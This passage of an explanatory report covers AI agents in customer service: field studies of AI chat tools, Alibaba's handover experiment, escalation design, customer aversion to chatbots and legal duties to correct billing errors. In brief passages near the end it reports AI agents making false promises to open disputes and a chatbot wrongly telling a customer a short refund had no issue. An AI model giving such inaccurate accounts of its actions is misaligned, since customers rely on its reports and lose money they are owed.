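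HMRC had a similar fault on a larger scale. The National Audit Office found that the dates for automatic VAT repayments did not match the payment deadlines set by penalty reforms in 2023. As a result, HMRC was paying extra interest on most repayments that businesses had submitted and HMRC had approved on time. HMRC's call handlers could not have corrected this fault, whatever tools they had.

HMRC's own checks in 2023–24 found that advisers had not fully followed procedure in 34% of the calls and letters it sampled, which the National Audit Office notes may lead to further queries. An AI agent that followed the steps more consistently could prevent some of those queries. About 9% of HMRC's calls and 25% of the post it scanned had also gone to the wrong team at first. Better routing would help, since the problem may be ordinary once it reaches the right team.

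### Faster replies to an old complaint

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) reports a field experiment in which AI improved the conversation but left the underlying fault alone. It studied 138 chat workers at a subscription company for a year from December 2020. The workers gained access on different dates to a tool that suggested replies, so the researchers could compare chats with and without it. The study covered more than 250,000 chats.

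Workers with the tool answered 22% faster, and customers' messages were more positive by the end of the chat. New workers gained the most. Customers' mood barely improved in chats about repeat complaints, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research.

The detailed results are less clear. On a scale with a maximum of 2, the tool improved mood by about 0.41 points in chats about cancelling a subscription, 0.26 in repeat complaints and 0.32 in a mixed group of other chats. The gap of 0.06 between repeat complaints and the mixed group has a standard error of 0.11, so the tool's smaller effect on repeat complaints could easily be chance.

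Zhang and Narayandas had a language model label whether each of the workers' messages showed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. In chats about cancellations, the tool led workers to offer more empathy, information and solutions. When one customer wanted to leave because of dietary restrictions, the tool suggested a low-fat version of the subscription. In repeat complaints, workers with the tool gave much more information and showed slightly more empathy, but offered about as many solutions as workers without it.

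One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The tool used the company's data to trace the problem to a newly opened fulfilment centre and guided the worker accordingly. The company offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company planned to do about the problem. This was like finding the conflict behind the wrong phone bill and refunding the money without repairing the broken link.

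The tool also cut response times most for repeat complaints, probably because the customer's history gave it a lot of information to use. A manager who looked only at speed would have concluded that the tool worked best on these complaints.

When a chatbot had already failed the customer, a very quick reply from the worker who took over could even do harm. Customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and a longer delay improved their mood. Workers copied the software's suggestions slightly less often after the chatbot had misunderstood someone, apparently because they sensed some of this suspicion or trusted the software less themselves. The tool dates from 2021 and could only suggest text, so the experiment cannot show how a current AI agent with access to the delivery system would have done, though somebody would still have had to fix the fulfilment centre.

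### When it pays to be tiresome

So far the company has wanted to put things right and found it difficult. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, consider a firm that can profit from the difficulty. Theirs is a mathematical model of a customer service department with two levels. First-level staff take every complaint but can pay out only a limited amount. To get more, the customer must go to a manager, which costs time and patience. They call this the hassle cost. Put simply, a customer escalates only if:

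extra money from the manager > hassle cost of reaching the manager

In the billing example, the first level can pay $25, so $45 is at stake. A customer who would rather lose $45 than spend another hour on the phone stops there. If 40 out of 100 customers with this claim stop, the firm keeps $1,800 that it owed them without having to refuse anyone. An earlier abstract, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), describes a firm that keeps payouts as low as it can while still honouring legitimate complaints. The firm saves money when people do not pursue legitimate complaints.

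In *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), Dukes and Zhu describe a call centre in India that worked for a seller of language-learning products. First-level staff could send a replacement or look up an order, but could not give refunds. Anyone who insisted on a refund had to ring the head office in the United States during business hours.

The model includes a more innocent reason for such rules, which is that hassle also puts off people with false claims. A customer who has to bring a supposedly broken laptop to the shop cannot invent the fault. A firm that cannot tell honest callers from dishonest ones might choose two levels for that reason alone, and honest customers would bear some of the hassle.

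Firms are more tempted to make redress difficult where customers have few alternatives. In one survey cited by Dukes and Zhu, people were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone companies. According to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, firms that depend on long-term customers have reason to make redress easier, though they probably charge higher prices to pay for it. If seeking redress is a greater burden for women or members of ethnic minorities, as some studies cited by Dukes and Zhu suggest, they will on average recover less of what they are owed.

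The argument explains why a firm might do this, but it doesn't show how many do. Dukes and Zhu interviewed call-centre managers and looked at more than a dozen companies. Zhu told the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020) that they had relied on anecdotes and published reports, and had not measured customer service across industries themselves. A firm might also set a low credit limit because new staff make mistakes.

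A containment target can have the same effect without anyone intending it. An AI agent that can explain a bill but not correct it is in effect a first level with a limit of zero. The containment rate improves when a customer gives up after the explanation instead of insisting on a person. The manager responsible for the target never sees the $70, because it is in another department's accounts. Targets for handling time have a similar effect. Seddon argues that they lead workers to close a problem without solving it, so that it soon comes back, and Bain warns that too much emphasis on them means fewer problems are solved at the first attempt.

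In 2023–24, HMRC played about a third of callers a message that pointed them to its online services, and in some cases ended the call afterwards. It plainly did this because its budget was tight. Only 28% of the people who heard such a message were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser. HMRC did not know how many of the callers it turned away had solved their problem online. To find out, it would need to know at least whether people who had used an online service later rang anyway, and it was developing measures to show this.

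AI could also reduce the hassle of claiming. An AI agent that answers immediately, at any hour, and can pay the $70 removes almost all of it. Customers would then claim more of what they are owed, which in the model is a cost to the firm. So the firms that gain most from hassle have the least reason to let their AI agent issue credits, even if the technology works perfectly.

### What AI can do with wider access

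A company that wants to repair its mistakes can remove most of the obstacles in the table. It can let the AI agent see the sales record as well as the billing record, tell it to compare them whenever a customer questions a charge, and set a rule for which one to trust. It can allow credits of up to, say, $100 where the order confirmation supports the customer, and send other cases to a person. The $70 would then fall within the limit, and the AI agent could set itself a reminder to check the next bill, which people easily forget to do.

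The risk is that the AI agent pays people who are owed nothing. Confident customers misled the models in Google DeepMind's tests, and some real customers will learn to sound confident. A limit on each credit keeps individual losses small, and requiring a matching order record means that a confident claim alone is not enough to get a credit. Money credited to a customer's own account is also fairly easy to recover on a later bill. A debt flag is harder to withdraw once it has reached an outside collector, so a company might reasonably let the AI agent grant credits on its own long before letting it handle collections.

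AI agents already handle some simpler failures, such as undelivered cards at Nubank. The courier or the bank is at fault in these cases, but the agent has only one record to check, a written procedure to follow and a cheap remedy to offer. To correct a wrong phone bill, an agent would need the same things from three or four departments.

An ordinary program, without a language model, could compare the two databases the night before the bills go out and list every account where the plan in the sales system differs from the plan in billing. That way, customers would not have to find the errors themselves. AI is more useful when a salesperson promised a price that nobody typed in and the evidence is in a chat transcript or a recorded call.

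AI can also help organisations find out why people call. Seddon had to listen for three days, while software can now transcribe and sort every call. Cedar did this with more than 20,000 billing calls to three healthcare providers. Only 5.7% of callers wanted to make a payment. About 11% wanted to understand what they owed, and 7.5% had questions about their insurance cover. At one group of doctors, 11% of calls came from patients with a bill already in collections, but the worker mentioned how to contact the collection agency in only 37% of those calls, partly because it was hard to tell which bill the patient meant. A provider could act on findings like these by rewriting its bills. Otto uses them to argue for specialised AI and does not report whether calls fell afterwards.

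The labels that software puts on calls are often wrong, as the Dialpad tests showed, but rough labels can be good enough for this purpose. If complaints about a price after a change of plan normally run at 100 a week and jump to 300, the jump will show even if the software misses half of them, as long as it misses about half every week. The choice of categories matters more. A system that files calls about the wrong phone bill under "billing inquiry" hides the broken link among thousands of ordinary questions. Seddon made the same point about people, who tend to sort calls by department when they should record what the customer wanted.

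He is scornful of software that tracks failure demand, because a company can know exactly how much it has and still not know how to get rid of it. An executive at Barclaycard Germany, quoted by CX Central, recalled being in that position. HMRC knew even less, as it had no breakdown of causes beyond the calls that chase progress. Software that supplied one would be useful there, as long as somebody then changed the process that caused the calls.

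The reported gains from preventing these calls are large, but they come from firms that sell advice on how to do it. Bain reports that leading banks have cut total demand by 20–40% within two years, worth about $20 million a year to a bank that spends $100 million on its call centres. CX Central's article, which presents the work of Seddon's firm, describes a British life insurer where failure demand fell from about 60% to 20% of contacts. The insurer had organised its call centres by product and left customers to find the right one through a phone menu. The most common request was for a valuation, whatever the product, so the company trained all its British staff to give one and changed its computer systems to match. Other departments dealt with faults on their side. The insurer then switched off the phone menu and stopped sending calls to India. Neither case had a comparison group, and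 preventing calls has its own costs, but much of the insurer's improvement came from departments that never spoke to customers. To prevent the wrong phone bill, somebody with authority over both sales and billing would have to learn that 50 plan changes a month were going missing.

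## Handing a customer from the AI system to a person

The customer with the wrong phone bill will probably end up talking to a person, because the AI agent cannot credit $70 or decide which record is right. How well the handover goes depends on whether it happens before the customer loses patience and how much the worker knows about the conversation so far.

### What triggers an escalation

An AI agent may hand a customer to a person when it cannot handle the request, when the customer is getting angry or asks for a person, or when a worker who is watching steps in. Most systems combine several of these triggers. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building AI agents, a developer can choose topics that always go to a worker. The software also transfers customers when it cannot match their message to any topic it covers, or when they type something like "talk to agent".

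Reserving topics only works for problems the company foresaw, and customers often change the subject. Someone may start with a question about a payment and go on to dispute a fee. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba deals with this. One program checks whether the request has moved outside what the AI agent can handle, and another looks for signs of frustration in the customer's messages. The worker assigned to the chat can also take over at any time.

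At the British bank NatWest, an AI agent asks customers about suspicious payments and sorts each case as fraud, a scam or a dispute so it can go to the right specialist team. A separate program ends the automated chat if the customer seems vulnerable or wants to stop (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, *Helping Customers in Distress*, 2026). In tests, this program caught more than 90% of the cases that needed a handover, and more than 90% of its handovers were justified.

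Precision can fall sharply in live use if a smaller share of customers need a person than in the test. Suppose a test contains 100 customers who need a person and 100 who do not, and the program judges 90% of each group correctly. It hands over 100 customers, 90 of them rightly. If only 50 of 1,000 live customers need a person, the same program would hand over 45 of them and 95 of the others, a precision of 32%. A bank may well accept that, since handing over fewer customers could leave more fraud victims talking to software.

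Anger is harder to detect than a request to stop. NatWest's experts and a language model each rated, yes or no, whether test conversations were likely to frustrate the customer. They agreed only about 60% of the time, when coin tosses would agree half the time. Alibaba's researchers gave a model detailed scoring rules and examples, and its five-point scores for customers' mood matched those of trained reviewers in 87% of cases. But that model scored the chats afterwards, for research, while a live system has to detect anger early enough to respond to it.

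A customer who plainly asks for a person may still not be transferred. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules decide when to transfer a customer, using a running record of clarifications and requests for a person. The record resets when the subject changes. A single keyword does not trigger a transfer, so a customer asking about an estate agent is not transferred for saying "agent". Depending on how the company sets the rules, customers could also have to ask for a person twice, and start again if they change the subject.

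Companies do not always mean the same thing by escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a specialist, promises that a person will get in touch, or links directly to a live chat. A phone number, an email address or a general help page does not count. An AI agent built directly in Copilot Studio answers a request for a person with a simple message by default, so it does not meet this standard until the developer adds a transfer step. NatWest's program would sometimes fall short too, because it may give a vulnerable customer a specialist team's direct number, although that is far more useful than a general helpline.

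### What the worker needs to know

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum that an AI agent should pass on. For the wrong phone bill, the package might look like this:

- the original request, in the customer's own words: "Why is my bill so high?"
- what the AI agent has done and where things stand: it has confirmed the customer's identity and found a $40 plan in the sales record and a $60 plan in billing, but has not credited anything
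- the reason for the handover: the $70 credit is above its limit
- the saved state of the case, so that work can resume from this point
- a suggested next step, clearly marked as a suggestion: check the order confirmation, then correct the plan.

Commercial tools can supply much of this. Copilot Studio can send the worker the whole conversation, the last topic, the details it has collected and a private note. If two topics store information under the same name, the most recent entry takes precedence, so when a customer has asked about two orders, the worker might see only one order number displayed. The other would still be in the transcript.

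A worker with several chats open may not have time to read that transcript. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found that the handover features of Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the history or a summary but don't check whether the worker has understood it. A summary is quicker to read but can pass on a misunderstanding. If an AI agent had summarised the complaint about the Sweetgreen gift card as "redemption link not working", the worker would have started on the wrong problem.

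Managers seem to rate handovers more highly than customers do. In a 2026 survey by Five9, which sells call-centre software, 96% of business decision-makers believed their handovers from AI to people kept the necessary context, but 83% of consumers said they at least sometimes had to repeat themselves after a transfer. Both groups could be right, because a customer who has had nine good transfers and one bad one can truthfully answer "sometimes".

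When one call-centre worker transfers a customer to another, the transfer is "warm" if the first worker explains the case to the second before leaving the call, and "cold" if the customer just goes into the next queue. In a survey reported in *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026), customers preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer. Chatbots have mostly offered only cold ones. A good handover package provides part of the benefit of a warm transfer, particularly if the worker opens with "I can see you were charged for the wrong plan" instead of "How can I help?"

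### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence on handovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. From 15 August, 302 supervised an AI agent that answered some of their chats, while the other 345 continued to answer every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 text chats, including chats from the first two weeks of August, before anyone had the AI agent, so Wang and colleagues could compare how much each group's results changed.

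The AI agent was allowed to handle only standard problems with a written procedure. These problems accounted for 39,432 chats, or 5.8% of the total. A worker supervised each of these chats, could take over from the agent and remained responsible for the outcome. The supervisors handled the rest of their chats from start to finish, as before.

An average chat lasted just under eight minutes. In 43% of cases, the customer got in touch again about the same problem within seven days. Only 17% of chats were rated, with an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. The table shows how the AI agent changed these results. The study's logarithmic estimates of chat length have been converted into percentages.

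| Chats | Share of total | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the AI agent | 5.8% | 15% shorter | +2.3 points (could be chance) | −0.41 |
| All others | 94.2% | 2% shorter | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.09 |
| Total | 100% | 3% shorter | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) |

The suited chats became faster, but customers liked them much less. It is uncertain whether they also led to more repeat contacts. The daily figures are compatible with anything from a very small decrease to an increase of about five percentage points, so they don't show that the AI agent solved problems as well as people did. When the researchers repeated the analysis hour by hour, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

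By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the total time saved came from chats that the AI agent was not involved in, because there were 16 times as many of them. The savings are also measured in chat length, which differs from the time a worker spends on a chat because Taobao's workers handled about three chats at once.

Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of the AI agent's chats into four groups to find out where the low ratings came from. They matched each chat with one that a worker without the AI agent had handled. The matched chats involved the same kind of problem, similar customers and workers, and first messages of similar mood and urgency.

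| What happened | Share | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Emotional escalation: the software detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
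| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.86 |

A person had to finish 65% of the chats that Alibaba had chosen as suitable for automation. Customers who asked for a person are not a distinct group. Payment problems made up 73% of the chats that the AI agent finished alone, but only 41% of the technical escalations. After-sales problems, such as disputes over a purchase, made up 3% of the chats the agent finished alone and about 20% of the technical escalations.

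Technical escalations delayed customers somewhat but did not measurably reduce their satisfaction. Emotional escalations had the worst results on every measure, but they were rare. Chats without any escalation account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, so better handovers alone would leave most of the dissatisfaction in place.

Customers in the chats without escalation were no more likely to come back, so Wang and colleagues suspect these customers disliked how the AI agent communicated. Some may also have given up.

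### Why late handovers go badly

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, because the software reacted only after the customer's frustration had built up. Technical escalations and workers' own interventions came much earlier, when customers were only mildly annoyed. After a late handover, the worker has to deal with the customer's mood as well as the original problem.

One of the study's example chats shows how this annoyance builds. A customer had paid 653 for a purchase and was refunded only 598. The AI agent apologised, but when the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, it replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over and began to check, but the customer was still asking, "Where is my money?" The worker confirmed the order number, found a service fee that the refund request had left out, and arranged to pay back the rest. As with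 the wrong phone bill, the AI agent had assumed that a transaction was correct because it had been processed. This customer ended the chat with thanks, but another might have been angry by the time the worker took over.

Workers also put somewhat less effort into the emotional escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, against about 10 in the other escalated chats. A language model classified them as proactive, for example explaining or following up without being asked, in 44% of the emotional chats and about 57% of the others. They asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think a chat can't be saved. That is plausible, but the differences are fairly small, and a worker who joins late may have less left to ask.

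A more serious weakness of the comparison between the groups is that Alibaba randomised which workers received the AI agent, but not which chats escalated or when. The emotional group contains only customers who became frustrated. Their matched counterparts started out in a similar mood, but most of them may never have become frustrated. Some of the difference in ratings would therefore appear even if the AI agent had annoyed no one. The chats without escalation have the opposite problem, since they probably include many of the easiest requests, which a person would also have settled quickly.

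The best evidence for acting early comes from the chats that workers took over, because repeat contacts may even have fallen. But workers chose these chats themselves and may have picked the ones they thought they could rescue.

### Why the other chats improved

The evidence for better ratings in chats without the AI agent is stronger, because it comes from the randomised comparison. Workers with the AI agent switched away from these chats less often and spent six seconds less on other things during each one, which accounts for most of the roughly eight-second drop in chat length. They had the same number of chats open at once, but the AI agent might now be handling one of them without much help.

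Pay may have encouraged them to use their spare attention in this way. Taobao's workers were freelancers who earned a fee for each chat. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied the fee by a bonus that depended on quality, while for suited chats it paid by volume alone. A worker with a few spare seconds therefore had good reason to spend them on ordinary chats, where a better rating meant more money. This shift in attention could partly explain both the neglect of frustrated customers and the improvement elsewhere.

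In Dada and colleagues' mathematical model, adding a chatbot can make it worthwhile for workers to give better service to the customers who still reach them, rather than reducing the number of workers a company should employ. Alibaba's workers seem to have improved their service on their own initiative, though the improvement was only 0.09 points on a five-point scale.

The experiment lasted 17 days and tested a system from 2024, when even the best model on τ-bench failed four in ten retail tasks. A current AI agent would probably need fewer technical escalations, but it might also handle harder requests, which could go wrong in ways that Taobao's customers never saw. Salaried staff might react differently from freelancers paid by the chat. On the phone, anger may be audible sooner than it would show in text, but the worker has to learn the details of the case while the customer waits in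 silence.

### Why customers avoid chatbots

Many customers try to avoid the handover by not starting with a chatbot. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. More than three-quarters of those who had used a chatbot got through in under a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who had gone to a person. But the chatbots resolved 34–42% of requests, while people resolved 79–87%.

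The researchers then tested how people weigh speed against the risk of failure. Participants chose between waiting for a person who would certainly solve the problem and starting at once with a chatbot that might fail, after which they would have to queue for a person anyway. The average time for the chatbot route is:

time with chatbot + chance of failure × (wait for a person + time with that person)

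If every stage takes 20 seconds, going straight to a person takes two stages, or 40 seconds. Trying a chatbot first also takes 40 seconds on average if it succeeds half the time (20 + 0.5 × 40), but 30 seconds if it succeeds three-quarters of the time. Many participants preferred to wait for the person even when the chatbot was faster on average.

Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion" and separate it into a dislike of being passed on and a dislike of not knowing whether that will happen. In one version of their experiment, they removed the word "chatbot" and all uncertainty, so participants chose between one stage and two. Someone who cared only about time would have picked the two-stage route in 5.5 of every 11 choices, but participants picked it about 4.4 times. They picked it even less often when they could not know in advance whether they would need the second stage.

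Dislike of machines played a smaller part. When the two routes worked the same way and only the label differed, participants split almost evenly between the chatbot and the person. The chatbot label put them off only when that route could involve a handover and the waits were longer. When real research assistants played the person, the share choosing the chatbot fell by another seven percentage points. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the study, also reports that people use chatbots less when the stakes are higher. But the stakes in the experiments were low, since participants waited about a minute for a fixed payment and had no bill of their own to correct.

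Surveys show a similar reluctance. Gartner (2026) questioned 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that the use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, despite progress in language models. Only 7% had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service, although 49% said they would have been willing to use one if the company had provided it. Some of that gap must come from companies that did not offer a chatbot, rather than from reluctance.

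Only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, according to Gartner. People often don't do what they say they would, as the gap between 49% and 7% suggests. But if even half of the rest stay away, a company that launches a weak chatbot will struggle to win them back with a better one.

Customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as the company's own chatbot, which suggests that outside tools were used in around 20% of recent contacts. Their use had nearly doubled in a year. An outside tool may explain a policy or help write a complaint, but it usually has no access to the customer's account, so many of these people still need to contact the company, which cannot see their earlier conversation with the tool. Some will also be confident about a wrong solution, which is what misled the models in Google DeepMind's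 tests.

Gartner reports that half the customers in a survey said generative AI made dealing with companies easier, while 87% considered it essential that companies using it also let them reach a person. Customers unwilling to use AI most often said that the option of switching to a person might change their minds. In some places, the law also requires companies using AI to offer this option.

Some customers want to reach a person because they expect to argue. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants the bank to cancel a fee. If a worker and then a supervisor refuse, the customer may shout but eventually moves on, whereas most people refused by a chatbot will insist on a person, even though the answer may be the same. Bain cites satisfaction scores of 40–50 for simple digital dealings with American banks and telecoms companies, and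 near or below zero for complicated ones. The scores show that complicated matters go badly online, but not that customers would have accepted the same refusal from a person, because Bain did not compare refusals by chatbots with refusals by people.

The argument could still help explain the low ratings on Taobao, where some customers may have resented a refusal from the AI system that they would have accepted from a worker. Bain expects people to get used to refusals from machines if they learn that a person gives the same answer, though this could take years. They would have little reason to do so at a company where a worker can pay a customer $25 but the AI agent can't pay anything.

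### Designing the handover

A company could hand a customer to a person after, say, two failed attempts to solve the problem, rather than waiting for an angry message. The Alibaba results make this reasonable to try. A company with enough chats could test it properly by handing over half its customers after two failures and the rest after four, then comparing how often each group contacts it again.

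Some requests should never start with the AI agent. Bain recommends sending complicated or high-stakes requests straight to a person once the software has identified them, and Gartner advises against making AI a compulsory first step for every issue. The technical escalations on Taobao suggest that customers forgive an AI agent that hands them over early when it can't help. These escalations also took 21% longer than chats handled by a person throughout, so sending technical requests to a worker from the start would save time.

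Customers who start with the AI agent should lose as little as possible if it fails. In experiments by Kagan and colleagues, people were more willing to try a chatbot that told them when it could not help, at least when waits were short. When waits were longer, it helped to tell people the average time for each route. The researchers also modelled a queue in which customers whose chatbot had failed waited 10% less for a person than those who had gone there directly. In the model, this cut staffing costs by up to 12–15%, because more people were willing to try the chatbot first. The calculations are based on an experiment with waits of seconds, so real savings could be very different, but moving these customers up the queue would cost little to try.

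The person who takes over needs more authority than the AI agent had. Even a perfect summary of a phone billing error is little use to a worker who can't approve more than $25. Workers also need a reason to care about the result and time to read the summary, which may mean handling fewer chats at once. Alibaba could have given them a reason by extending its quality bonus to the chats they took over.

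It is less clear whether the same people should supervise the AI agent and serve customers themselves. Wang and colleagues think specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but would spend their days with customers the software had already annoyed and could gradually lose touch with ordinary cases. The company would also lose the improvement in other chats, which came from workers who did both jobs. On Taobao, other chats were 94% of the total, so there was a good case for combining the roles. A company whose AI agent handles most of its contacts would have less to lose by separating the roles.

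## Legal duties to correct errors and to let customers reach a person

The customer with the wrong phone bill has so far depended on the company's goodwill to correct it. If a similar mistake appeared on a credit card or bank statement in the United States, federal law would require the company to deal with it by a deadline. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have held companies responsible for false statements by their chatbots. Spain has passed a law that entitles many customers to speak to a person.

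### Errors on credit cards and bank accounts

The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* contains Regulation Z's rule on credit card billing errors, with official comments. These errors include arithmetic mistakes, payments the card issuer failed to credit, and charges for goods that never arrived. The father who paid by credit card for a Sweetgreen gift card that never came could probably have used this rule. He would not have had to contact Sweetgreen first, so its confused replies would not have mattered.

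The customer must write to the address the card issuer gives for disputes. The letter must arrive within 60 days of the issuer sending the first statement with the error. Someone who notices a monthly overcharge only on the third statement may already be too late to dispute the first charge.

The issuer then has 30 days to acknowledge the letter, unless it settles the matter sooner, and two complete billing cycles, up to 90 days, to resolve it. In the meantime the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report the customer as delinquent for not paying it. An issuer that misses the deadline generally has to credit the money and cannot take it back, even if evidence in its favour turns up later.

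Regulation E covers debit cards, cash machines and electronic transfers, where the money has usually left the account already, so its deadlines are shorter. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank normally has ten business days to decide whether an error occurred, and must correct any error within one business day of finding it. The bank can take up to 45 days to decide if it provisionally credits the account within those ten days and lets the customer use the money. For some transactions, including debit card purchases in shops, the limit is 90 days. The bank may not charge for correcting the error.

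| | Credit cards (Regulation Z) | Debit cards and transfers (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's deadline | 60 days from the first statement with the error | The same |
| Form of notice | In writing | By phone or in writing |
| Does a call answered by an AI agent count? | No | Probably, if the customer rings the number the bank gives for errors |
| Does a chat with an AI agent count? | Only if the issuer has named that chat as a way to give notice | Probably, unless the bank requires another route |
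| Company's deadline | 90 days at most | 10 business days, or usually 45 days with a provisional credit |

### Reporting an error to an AI agent

"Probably" appears twice in the table because the rules do not mention AI agents. Under Regulation E, the test is whether the bank received the notice, and there is no rule about who or what must answer the phone. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* confirms that spoken notice is enough. The bank may ask for written confirmation within ten business days, but it cannot wait for that before it starts investigating.

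A bank can require customers to use a particular phone number or address, but it must have reasonable procedures for redirecting people who try another route. An AI agent in the bank's app should therefore at least give the customer the right number. If the agent answers a report of an unknown payment by explaining how to read a statement, the bank has probably broken the rule.

The AI agent also has to recognise when a customer is reporting an error. Asking whether the rent has gone out is a routine inquiry, but asking why it went out twice starts the deadline. If the software labels both calls "payment question", the bank could be facing a legal deadline that nobody there knows about.

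With credit cards, the customer bears more of the risk. An electronic notice counts only if the issuer's statement of billing rights allows it and the customer sends it as the statement instructs. A customer could explain the error fully to an AI agent, be told that the company will look into it, and still miss the 60-day deadline for written notice.

A complaint quoted in the CFPB report on chatbots shows how this could happen. A bank's chat service promised to open a dispute and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours. The following week, neither was on the customer's account. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened a dispute and promised to open one, but apparently did not. The complaint does not make clear whether these agents were people or software, but τ-Voice found AI agents making the same kind of false promise.

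Both regulations let a company correct an error exactly as the customer describes it, without an investigation. An AI agent could therefore credit a small disputed charge immediately, provided the company also sends the required notice. A card issuer must carry out a reasonable investigation before rejecting a claim. Reading the disputed entry back to the customer is unlikely to be enough, and under Regulation E a bank sometimes has to check information in its own records beyond the payment instruction. The wrong phone bill would require the same kind of search.

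### The regulator's report on chatbots

The CFPB published its report in June 2023, when each of the ten largest American commercial banks already used a chatbot. It warned that banks could break the law if their software failed to recognise that a customer was exercising a legal right, for example because the customer didn't use the right keyword. In its press release, the regulator advised financial companies not to make a chatbot their main form of customer service when it clearly could not meet customers' needs.

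Some complaints in the report concern people the software could not help at all. One person received a debt collection notice from a company they had never dealt with. The phone menu asked for account details, and the online chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. The report relies on complaints like this one, so it gives examples of what can go wrong without measuring how often it happens.

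The CFPB's chatbot report created no new duties and, according to a footnote, does not interpret any regulation. In May 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, which it listed in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The chatbot report is not on the list, but the CFPB's website now labels the press release as archived and possibly outdated. The report is best read as a description of the problem in 2023.

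Regulations Z and E are binding rules, so the withdrawal of guidance did not change them. But enforcement may have weakened. In the same notice, the CFPB said it was cutting enforcement back to what the law strictly requires, and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

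Moffatt applied for a refund within a week of his trip and enclosed the death certificate, but Air Canada refused. According to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024), he spent another two and a half months trying to get the money, and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. He reached an employee, who admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

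He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that the link led to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

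Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. He was awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages (roughly the difference between the two fares), C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Few people would hire a lawyer for that amount, and a company could easily decide that paying the occasional claim costs less than fixing its chatbot.

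The decision is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal rather than a court. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) adds that the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and apparently did not rely on any disclaimer. Another company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might argue that a wrong answer was not negligent.

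### Later cases

That defence would not have helped a German company in a case decided in May 2026. Aesthetify runs a cosmetic medicine practice, and its chatbot wrongly told people that the two doctors in charge were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that sued, the website itself had never made this claim. It had advertised the specialist qualifications of other doctors, some of whom had already left. The chatbot may have confused the two groups.

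The Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the false statements under Germany's unfair competition law. It held that Aesthetify would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). This goes further than the Canadian ruling, which depended on a lack of reasonable care. But the consumer organisation wanted the statements stopped, and nobody claimed compensation. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026.

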